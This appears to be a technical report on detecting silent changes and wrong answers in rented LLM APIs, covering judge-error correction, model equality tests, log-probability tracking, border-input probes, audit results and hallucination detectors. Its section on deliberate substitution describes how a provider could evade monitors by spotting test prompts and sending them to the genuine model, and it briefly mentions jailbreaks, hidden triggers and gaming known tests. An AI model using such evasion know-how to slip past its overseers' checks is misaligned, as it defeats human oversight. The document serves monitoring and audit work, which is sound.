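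*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the same derivation under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. If the detector flags 4% of answers, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimated failure rate is 0.01/0.77, or 1.3%. Out of 10,000 answers, the detector flags 400, of which 104 are real failures and 296 are false alarms. It misses another 26 failures.

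The insurer has to estimate recall and specificity too, from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that takes this into account. For *n* answers checked by the detector, *m*<sub>0</sub> labelled sound answers and *m*<sub>1</sub> labelled failures, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_0} + \pi^2\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

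With 10,000 checked answers and 200 labelled examples of each type, the 95% interval around 1.3% runs from zero to about 4.4%. Increasing the labelled sound answers from 200 to 2,000 narrows it to between 0.2% and 2.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the traffic is sound. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and then adding whichever type of example narrows the interval most.

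Published work often relies on small labelled sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used these rates to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs. The correction allowed for the uncertainty in both rates, but with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If an insurer used a detector with that much uncertainty and it flagged 4% of answers, the insurer couldn't rule out that every flag was false.

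A wrong value for recall can hide a real decline. If recall is 0.40 instead of 0.80, the same 4% flag rate means a failure rate of 2.7%, about twice the estimated 1.3%. Suppose an unannounced change doubles the failure rate from 1.3% to 2.6%, and the new errors are subtler, so recall drops from 0.80 to 0.40. The detector still flags 4.0% of answers and the corrected estimate falls to 1.2%, so the insurer would conclude that its assistant had improved slightly.

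*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in comparisons between models. The formula divides by *r* + *s* − 1, so a weak detector magnifies any error in the assumed rates. On biology questions, *r* + *s* − 1 for one judge model was 0.38 on answers from one model but 0.09 on answers from another. A comparison in the same study that used one correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. An insurer that keeps its old correction after the provider has changed the model is, in effect, also using one correction for two models.

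Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing a correction. They show that it stays valid when the proportion of right and wrong answers changes, if the detector's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's examples break that condition because the judge recognised one model's errors less reliably. A deployer can't tell whether the condition holds without labelling some current answers. In Fiedler's simulations, the steadiest method was PPI++, which estimates accuracy from newly labelled answers and refines the estimate with the judge's verdicts on the rest. Xie proposes recalibrating once an alarm shows that behaviour has changed. But no alarm would go off in the example of the subtler errors, so the insurer also needs to label a sample on a fixed schedule.

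### Finding the cause of a change

Even a correct alarm shows only that the outputs have changed. Chauvin and colleagues designed their test to detect a change from any cause, so a positive result could come from a quantised model or an edited system prompt.

The deployer can narrow down the causes by running its probe set and live traffic through a second endpoint and comparing the results. An open-weight model on the deployer's own machines is a useful choice because it can't change without the deployer's knowledge. If that model's probe scores fall, the scoring is probably at fault.

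| Probes on the rented model | Probes on the deployer's own model | Live traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Steady | Worse | A change behind the provider's endpoint |
| Steady | Steady | Worse | The deployer's documents or code, or its customers' questions |
| Worse | Worse | Worse or steady | The software or judge model that scores the answers |
| Worse | Steady | Steady | A change that affects requests customers rarely make, or chance |

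A deployer can also probe the same rented model on another cloud. If scores fall only on the usual cloud, the cause is more likely to be that cloud's hardware, routing or filters than the model's weights. If scores fall on both, the provider may have changed the model or updated the same filter everywhere. When both endpoints are equally noisy, comparing their changes takes about twice as many probes as measuring one change.

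Comparisons over time are also weaker because customers and documents may change between the two periods. For causes under its own control, the insurer can run an experiment instead. If it suspects a new system prompt, it can send a random tenth of today's requests with the old one. Both groups of requests then go to the same provider, with a similar mix of customers and documents, so a clear difference in results points to the prompt. The insurer can't test the provider's changes this way because it can't run requests through last month's filters.

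### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people who can only query a system can't audit it rigorously. The auditors they discuss look for dangerous or unfair behaviour, which is harder than noticing that a service has become worse, but some of their premises also apply to a deployer.

An AI system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or hidden triggers. A deployer has an advantage because its customers supply the inputs that matter to the business. It can estimate the failure rate in actual use from a random sample of their requests, however many other inputs exist. Attackers don't choose requests at random, though, so untested inputs are still a problem for security.

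Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. The deployer of an assistant that answers questions doesn't need a guarantee and can accept a failure rate below about 0.1%. Reviewing 3,000 outputs and finding no failures supports that rate if the sampling was random and the scoring correct. A low average failure rate is not enough for an agent that can make payments, because one failure may cost more than all the sound transactions earn.

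Another premise is that outsiders can't study a system's parts separately. This makes it harder for a deployer to tell whether the model or a filter caused a rise in refusals, but the deployer can still detect the rise. The premise that a model's explanations of its own decisions are unreliable also matters more for diagnosis than for detection. An insurer can recognise a wrong answer about a rental car without knowing why the model gave it, although a regulator may later ask for the reason.

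Casper and colleagues warn that test results depend on the choice of questions, and that a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A deployer can reduce this risk by keeping its probes private and checking them against live traffic. Poorly chosen probes can still miss a decline, because the score on a set of only easy questions will stay at 100% while harder answers get worse.

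*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and values it partly because queries test the system as it behaves in practice. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss a routing error or a faulty filter that affects every customer. Objections to relying on black-box access are therefore weak for frequent failures that the deployer can score, but strong for attacks, very rare faults and irreversible actions.

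### When the customers change

All these calculations become harder to interpret if customers start asking different questions. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 92% of routine questions and 72% of difficult ones correctly, and difficult questions make up 10% of traffic. Its overall accuracy is 90%. After a hailstorm, the difficult share rises to 25% and accuracy falls to 87%. The drop is a real problem for the insurer, but the provider didn't cause it, because the model hasn't changed.

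The insurer can correct for this by comparing accuracy within each type of question, or by weighting the types by their shares before the storm. Either method works only for question types the insurer has recorded. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the main challenges in checking whether deployed systems still work as intended, and describe how often to monitor as an open question.

A deployer also can't work out from theory how large a change to expect. To detect a fall from 90% to 89.5%, the insurer would need about 58,000 scored answers in each of the two samples it compares, which few firms could afford. If silent changes are usually that small, a deployer needs more sensitive probes, such as prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two answers. Only experiments can show how well such probes work and how many real errors a detector catches.

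## Tests of methods that detect a changed model

Researchers first looked for changes by putting exam questions to a model and comparing its scores. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran several benchmarks on versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the 2023 study compared openly different versions. That study therefore couldn't show whether a provider changes a model it describes as fixed. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer methods are cheaper because they test only whether an endpoint still gives the same mix of answers as before, not whether the answers are right.

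### Why identical requests get different answers

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for statistics. If a deployer saved the answer to one prompt and raised an alarm whenever a later answer differed by a word, it would get false alarms even if the provider changed nothing. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the returned log probabilities fluctuated around an average. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a fluctuation can change the first word of an answer, and every later word depends on the first.

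Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab have proposed software that gives the same result for any batch size, but only the provider can install it. The deployer therefore has to measure how much answers vary when the model stays the same and raise an alarm only when new answers differ by more than that.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this in *Model Equality Testing* by counting matching tokens. Their test uses 25 prompts, each a random string of 100 characters from Wikipedia that the model has to continue. For each prompt, the tester collects about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens from the endpoint and ten from a reference, at the same temperature. For any two continuations *y* and *y′* of the same prompt, *k*(*y*, *y′*) is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the reference *P* and the endpoint *Q* is

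$$D = \overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q),$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. Suppose two continuations from the same source match at 20 of the 50 positions on average, but continuations from different sources match at only 17. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If the two sources were the same model, *D* would be close to zero.

To find out whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester shuffles all the continuations into two random groups, recalculates *D*, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the test raises an alarm.

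The test needs only text from the endpoint. It compares that text with output from a copy of the published weights or, for a closed model, with answers saved earlier from the same endpoint. In simulations on five open models, its median power to detect versions that were quantised or had a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in word choice) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It also detected a short round of fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A deployer's test prompts therefore don't have to cover the same subject as the provider's update.

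Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a different comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once and to a trusted local copy of the model 100 times. For every answer, the tester uses the local copy to rank each token by how likely the copy was to choose it next, with the most likely token ranked first. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made of likely tokens gets a low score.

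Next, the tester finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If both come from the same model, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to have any rank, and over 100 prompts the ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, spread evenly. If they bunch towards one end, the endpoint is probably serving something else. A standard test, Cramér–von Mises, measures how uneven the ranks are.

This method needs a local copy that can score tokens, so it works only for open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a substitute model answered from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that could not detect substitution would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Against models quantised to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 0.64 for Llama, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. Against 8-bit Gemma and Mistral it averaged 0.05, no better than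 chance, and Gao and colleagues' test did barely better. Both tests easily detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

### Tracking log probabilities

A much cheaper test is possible if the endpoint returns log probabilities. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and receives the log probabilities of the most likely candidate tokens, often the top 20. The tester does this about ten times, averages each candidate's log probability, and repeats the process later. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages. Shuffling responses between the old and new sets shows how large a difference chance could produce.

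In the first section's example, an update raises the lower of two tokens' scores from 1 to 1.1. The two log probabilities shift by 0.028 and 0.072, so the statistic is 0.05.

Chauvin and colleagues compared methods using TinyChange, a benchmark they built by making small, known changes to open models. They produced 290 variants of five models with up to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning for between 1 and 512 steps, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise to them. They measured each method's performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an ROC AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

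| Test | ROC AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the strongest evidence for the log-probability test over exam questions is its lower cost and its ability to detect very small changes, such as a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a cheap type of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. One LoRA step changed a small test model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

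Few deployers can use this test because it needs log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to many providers. In March 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI among the companies that returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but GPT-6 Astra now returns none.

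### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin and colleagues introduced B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) in February 2026. It is nearly as sensitive as methods that use log probabilities, but needs only the model's text output. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

A low temperature makes a small update easier to detect when two tokens are nearly tied. If tokens A and B are tied and an update raises A's score by 0.1, A's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 52.5%, which takes thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.1 it rises to 73%, and at 0.01 to 99.995%, so an endpoint that used to return A and B equally often now returns A almost every time. If A already led B by a full point, the same update at a temperature of 0.1 would raise A's probability from 99.995% to 99.998%, which is too small a change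 to notice.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let *g* be the gap between the two scores, *T* the temperature, and *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>) the leading token's probability. If an update moves the gap by a small amount *δ*, the probability moves by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*/*T*. A single answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The squared ratio of signal to noise for one answer is therefore

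$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 \approx \frac{[\,p(1-p)\,\delta/T\,]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

When the tokens tie, *p* is one half and the ratio is *δ*²/4*T*², which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. When one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly like *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>, faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tied tokens and for almost every direction an update could move the weights. The calculation assumes a shift small enough to leave the tie nearly intact, but a larger shift is even easier to detect because it removes one of the tokens.

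Ties are common enough to find by trial because computers round the scores and the fluctuations described earlier blur small gaps. Without these effects, exact ties would almost never occur, since scores can take any value. The tester sends short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at the lowest temperature. Any prompt whose replies start with different tokens is a border input. A two-way tie has a ¼ chance of giving the same token all three times, so this search misses a quarter of such ties.

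Three tries per prompt are nevertheless close to the best choice. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, finding one takes about 400 requests with two or three tries per prompt and about 456 with four, because the extra tries mostly go to prompts that aren't border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services where they looked.

Once it has its border inputs, the deployer samples each of them 50 times as a reference. To check the endpoint later, it samples each three times. In the simplest version of the test, a token that appears in one sample but not in the other signals a change. If *k* tokens tie, and the two samples have sizes *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, the chance of a false mismatch is at most

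$$k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tied tokens and 50 reference samples, the first term is practically zero. The second is 2 × (½)³, or 25%, because three new samples can all show the same token by chance. If an update has left only one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only if all 50 reference samples showed that token, which has a probability of at most 2<sup>−50</sup>. If the update leaves the tie intact, the test can't detect it.

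A false-alarm rate of 25% is too high for hourly checks, and raising an alarm for a mismatch on any of five prompts would increase it to 76%. Chauvin and colleagues measure how far the new mix of tokens on each prompt is from the reference mix, then average the distances over five prompts. For a two-way tie, the distance is ½ when all three samples agree and ⅙ when they split two to one. If the model has not changed, all five prompts reach ½ with probability (¼)<sup>5</sup>, so an alarm that requires all five is false in about 0.1% of checks. Requiring only four raises that rate to 1.6%, but can also catch an update that breaks only four of the ties. With hourly checks, even 0.1% means eight or nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait for the next check to confirm the result.

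Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on TinyChange variants of nine open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. With hourly checks costing $2.2 a year, it reached an ROC AUC of 0.9. The next-best black-box method, Model Equality Testing at zero temperature, needed $67 to reach 0.88 and scored 0.61 at B3IT's cost. B3IT scored 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning. The models tested are far smaller than the ones most firms rent. An ROC AUC of 0.9 means that in one comparison out of ten, an unchanged model is rated more likely to have changed than a model that did change. The figure therefore doesn't show how many changes B3IT would catch at the very low false-alarm rate that hourly monitoring requires.

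| Method | What the endpoint must provide | What the deployer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Published weights or the endpoint's earlier answers |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | Text | A local copy of the same open-weight model |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | The endpoint's earlier responses |
| B3IT | Text, with a temperature near zero and a visible first token | The endpoint's earlier responses |

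### What the live audits found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran their test on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and compared each with the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave a different mix of answers from the published weights, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A single comparison doesn't show whether an endpoint changes over time.

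Chauvin and colleagues collected log probabilities every hour from 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. Two appeared on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower than 37.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

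The researchers used strict criteria because they had no ground truth. They counted a change only if the average log probability shifted by more than 1.0 (20 times the shift in the two-token example) and by at least 12 standard deviations more than usual for that endpoint. The count therefore probably contains few false alarms but leaves out many small changes.

Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 endpoints that OpenAI served itself, over a combined 6.9 years of tracking. If such an endpoint had one large change about every two years, there would still be about a 5% chance of detecting none in that much tracking, so the result is compatible with an occasional change. The evidence is weaker still because the 19 endpoints probably share much of their infrastructure. Over the same period, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A firm that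 rents a model through a cloud company therefore can't assume that its endpoint is as stable as the original provider's.

In the B3IT audit, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below one half for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of these changes is the best documented in any of the audits. Together AI, a hosting company, recorded in its changelog that on 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers could have learned of the switch from the changelog but not from the model's name. Two other changes, to a DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar redirection that Together AI had announced for the same model a few days earlier.

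Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 a year per endpoint, almost three times the rate in the log-probability audit. The two rates come from different endpoints and thresholds, and the higher one is based on only eight changes.

A firm can learn little from either rate about today's most expensive models. The log-probability audit could include only endpoints that return log probabilities, which excluded Anthropic's. For the B3IT audit, the researchers began with 93 candidates and kept those on which they found a border input. The candidates included some well-known closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the average price was only $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own platform, but searches of up to 15,000 requests found none for the same model on Amazon's cloud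 and none for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on a separate sample of 131 endpoints that cost no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, and found at least one on 78% of them. B3IT failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token the model produced. A deployer can't run B3IT on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 for the same reason, and because users can't set the temperature on those models.

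A firm that rents one of these models can still use Model Equality Testing on the visible answers, with its own saved answers as the reference. One run produces 250 answers of 50 tokens, or 12,500 visible tokens. If reasoning took up 128 of every 148 output tokens, as in the OpenAI example in the first section, the firm would pay for about 92,500 tokens in total. At GPT-4.1's output price of $12 per million tokens, each run would cost $1.11, and a daily check would cost about $400 a year. The test would probably be less sensitive than in Gao and colleagues' simulations, because random differences in the reasoning make the answers vary more even when the model stays the same.

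### One model name, many configurations

Some providers return a label meant to show which configuration answered a request. OpenAI's is called system_fingerprint, and its documentation advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of a change on OpenAI's side. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested this advice in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt, with the same settings and from one account, to six OpenAI model names and recorded 69,600 values of the label.

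Even the most stable name, the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different values, and the most common value appeared in only 18.8% of its responses. Two requests to that version, picked at random from those two months, would have had different labels at least 81% of the time. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 values. An insurer that raised an alarm whenever the label changed would be investigating constantly. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

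Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a pinned name doesn't identify one fixed system, so nobody can be sure that last month's safety test applies to today's system. This is a fair conclusion about the name, but a different configuration doesn't always behave differently. Two configurations can differ in hardware or serving software and give practically the same answers. That may be why Chauvin and colleagues saw no large shift on OpenAI's endpoints the year before, although the two studies cover different periods.

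The findings do complicate change detection. If a pinned model name constantly rotates among dozens of configurations, a reference sample from one afternoon may include only some of them, and a later sample may look different even though the provider has introduced nothing new. A deployer can reduce this risk by collecting its reference sample at different hours over several days. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that existing black-box tests were not designed to tolerate so much variation.

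### Providers that substitute on purpose

A company that hosts a model has a financial reason to serve a smaller or more heavily quantised one under the same name. None of the audits shows that a provider did so to deceive its customers. Cai and colleagues asked how well the available tests would work if a provider tried to deceive customers this way.

The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the models typically named their family and developer but couldn't reliably state their size or whether they were quantised. A hidden system prompt telling a model it was Llama, made by Meta, usually made it identify itself that way. Software trained to recognise a model's style was no better at detecting quantised copies. This kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier research, but it scored around 50%, no better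 than chance, on original and quantised versions of the same model.

Cai and colleagues also got worse results from Model Equality Testing than its inventors did. On smaller models quantised to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, the level expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues also found 8-bit copies hard to detect. The median power of 77.4% was for a range of changes, some much larger than 8-bit quantisation, so a deployer shouldn't expect the test to detect careful quantisation that often.

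A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. The smaller that share, the more the answers as a whole look like the original model's. The provider can also watch for test prompts, such as the letter "x" sent every hour, and send those to the genuine model. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test around ordinary user prompts, each sent once, although they had not tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. An insurer can make its own test prompts harder to recognise by mixing them with real traffic and rewording them regularly.

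The risk is probably greatest when a firm buys access through a reseller, because a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model keeps the difference in price. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers this situation for 16 models, including closed ones from the Claude and GPT families, and builds a reference for each from an endpoint that serves the claimed model. It tests whether a reseller has replaced the model and estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute. An insurer could make a similar comparison by buying a small amount of access directly from the model's developer.

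Proving whether a model has changed would require the provider's help. Cai and colleagues, like Ristea and Mavroudis, discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can sign each response together with a record of the weights and software that produced it. Any change to the weights or software would change the record, so the deployer wouldn't need statistical tests to detect it. But only the provider can install the hardware, run it honestly and manage the keys.

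### Harmless changes and missed faults

The insurer needs to know whether its customers are getting worse answers, but even a perfect change detector would show only that something had changed. Some of the changes in these studies would matter to almost no one. When Zhu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' method to test a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the method reported a difference in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. Once they restored the space, the method reported a difference in only 21% of trials. In the log-probability audit, one of the changes on the provider Chutes altered the tokens but not their probabilities, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text. B3IT can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is also unlikely to affect answers about rental cars.

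To bring the test closer to the deployer's task, Gao and colleagues suggest comparing whether each answer passes an automatic check, such as whether it gives the correct rental limit, instead of comparing tokens. The test then raises an alarm only if accuracy changes. This makes the test less sensitive, because a single pass or fail contains much less information than 50 tokens.

A firm can save money by running a larger test only when a sensitive change detector raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for this purpose. The insurer could check its border inputs every hour and run its full probe set of about 600 insurance questions only after an alarm. If accuracy has not dropped, it can record the change and keep using the model. It then has to find new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

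The opposite error, missing a real fault, is harder to fix. Suppose a fault makes 1% of a provider's servers return nonsense. Fifteen probe requests, three on each of five prompts, have only a 14% chance of reaching a faulty server, and one strange token among 15 would barely move the average. Larger faults can also go undetected. In 2025, Anthropic's infrastructure faults affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a prompt normally produced two tokens equally often, and every faulty request returned the same one, that token's share would rise from 50% to 58%. The deployer would need about 300 samples of that prompt to detect the difference reliably.

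Some faults never show up in such probes, however many the deployer sends. A one-letter prompt can't reveal an error that affects only long documents, and a test of the first token can miss a change that makes answers stop too early. If the provider keeps routing a customer's requests to the same servers, the probes may never reach the faulty servers.

Live traffic covers a much wider range of inputs. If a fault affects 1% of requests, an insurer with 1,000 requests an hour would receive about ten bad answers an hour, in its customers' actual conversations and with their long documents. It can act on these answers only if its monitoring layer detects that they are wrong.

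## Tests of methods that detect wrong answers

The insurer can hold back an answer about rental cars for only a second or two, so it has to check the answer in that time to stop a wrong one from reaching the customer. It can do this with a few lines of code, with a small model on its own server, by asking the question several times, or by having a second large model grade the first. The most expensive checks are not always the most accurate.

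### Rules

A rule is ordinary code, so it adds almost no delay or cost. A format rule can reject an empty reply or a claim form with no date. A business rule compares the answer with something the insurer already knows. For example, the policy database records whether a customer bought rental cover. If the assistant tells a customer without that cover that his policy pays for a rental, a rule can block the message. The insurer rarely knows the correct answer to anything else before the reply goes out.

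Extracting the claim from free text is the hard part, because the assistant can say "you're covered" in many ways. The insurer can ask the model to return a few fields along with its text, such as yes or no for cover and a daily limit, and apply the rule to those fields. The text might still contradict them. For common questions, the insurer's software can avoid this by writing the sentence from the fields instead of using the model's text.

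Rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, researchers planted errors in worked solutions. Their deterministic checks flagged none of the conceptual errors, and four judge models labelled at most about a third of them as errors. An insurance assistant would make a similar error if it answered a customer whose car had broken down by quoting a rental limit that matches the policy but applies only after a crash.

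### Checking claims against documents

A grounding check compares the answer with the passages that the insurer's software retrieved. The software splits the answer into claims and uses a model to judge whether the passages support each one. If the claim is that the customer will get $40 a day for a rental, a passage that lists $40 supports it and one that lists $30 contradicts it. If no passage mentions rentals, the claim is unsupported.

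The cheapest version compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested such a method with a threshold set to catch 95% of errors. The method raised no false alarms on artificial errors, but it wrongly flagged 88% of the sound answers among 300 from RAGTruth, a collection of real model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. One likely reason is that sentences with opposite meanings, such as "your policy pays for a rental" and "your policy does not pay for a rental", have close embeddings because they share almost the same words and topic.

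A model trained for the task does much better because it reads the claim and the passage together. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and tested it on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. The model flagged 916 answers, of which 740 contained errors according to the human labels. It caught 78.5% of the wrong answers (its recall) and falsely flagged about 10% of the sound ones. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports almost the same rates, 77.7% and 9.3%, for a model with only 4 billion parameters. That model's balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of sound answers that pass, averaged 75.7% over several benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. An insurer could therefore run a competitive grounding check on its own hardware.

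Errors are rarer in live traffic than in the RAGTruth test, where about 35% of answers contained them, so a larger share of flags will be false. If 2% of the insurer's 1,000 hourly answers are wrong, a detector with a recall of 78.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10% catches about 16 of the 20 wrong answers but also flags 98 correct ones, so only about one flag in seven marks a wrong answer.

RAGTruth's labels are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a second round of labelling on 408 RAGTruth examples, which raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Some of the false alarms in studies that used the original labels were probably real errors, and the detectors may also have missed errors that nobody had marked.

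Even a perfect grounding check will pass an answer that accurately repeats an outdated policy.

### Asking the model again

A model that lacks the information to answer a question often gives a different answer each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to detect confabulations, defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one.

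The deployer first sends the same prompt several times, usually ten. A language model or a smaller entailment model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, however differently they are worded. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose the insurer asks the model ten times whether a policy pays for a rental car. In six answers, the policy pays up to $40 a day. In three, it doesn't pay, and in one, it pays only if another driver caused the crash. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and zero if they all agreed. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the insurer would hold this answer back.

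Now suppose the retrieved passage is out of date and the limit has fallen to $30. All ten answers give the limit as $40, in different wordings. They form one group, so the entropy is zero, the same score a correct answer would get if the model repeated it ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

The original method weights the groups of answers by token probabilities, but a version that only counts the answers in each group performed about as well. A deployer with black-box access can use this version. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average ROC AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on exact wordings. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

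Later comparisons are less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions in *OpenHalDet*. Semantic entropy, using five samples per question, scored only 0.59–0.66 on question answering with four open models of 3–14 billion parameters. In *BEACON* (2026), which promotes a rival method, it scored 0.595. The smaller number of samples may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers, which adds labelling errors.

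Li and colleagues also compared detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors averaged 0.61–0.68, depending on which model wrote the answers. The worst method was asking a model how confident it was, which scored 0.58 on the smallest Llama model. Three methods that compare repeated answers scored 0.68–0.69 on that model. Detectors that read the model's internal signals did no better on average (0.66), although the best reached 0.75.

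In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured consistent errors separately. They called an error consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36–0.54 on consistent ones, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. In the Llama and Qwen families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. If that trend continued in today's much larger models, repeated sampling would catch a smaller share of their mistakes. None of these studies tested repeated sampling on a current flagship model.

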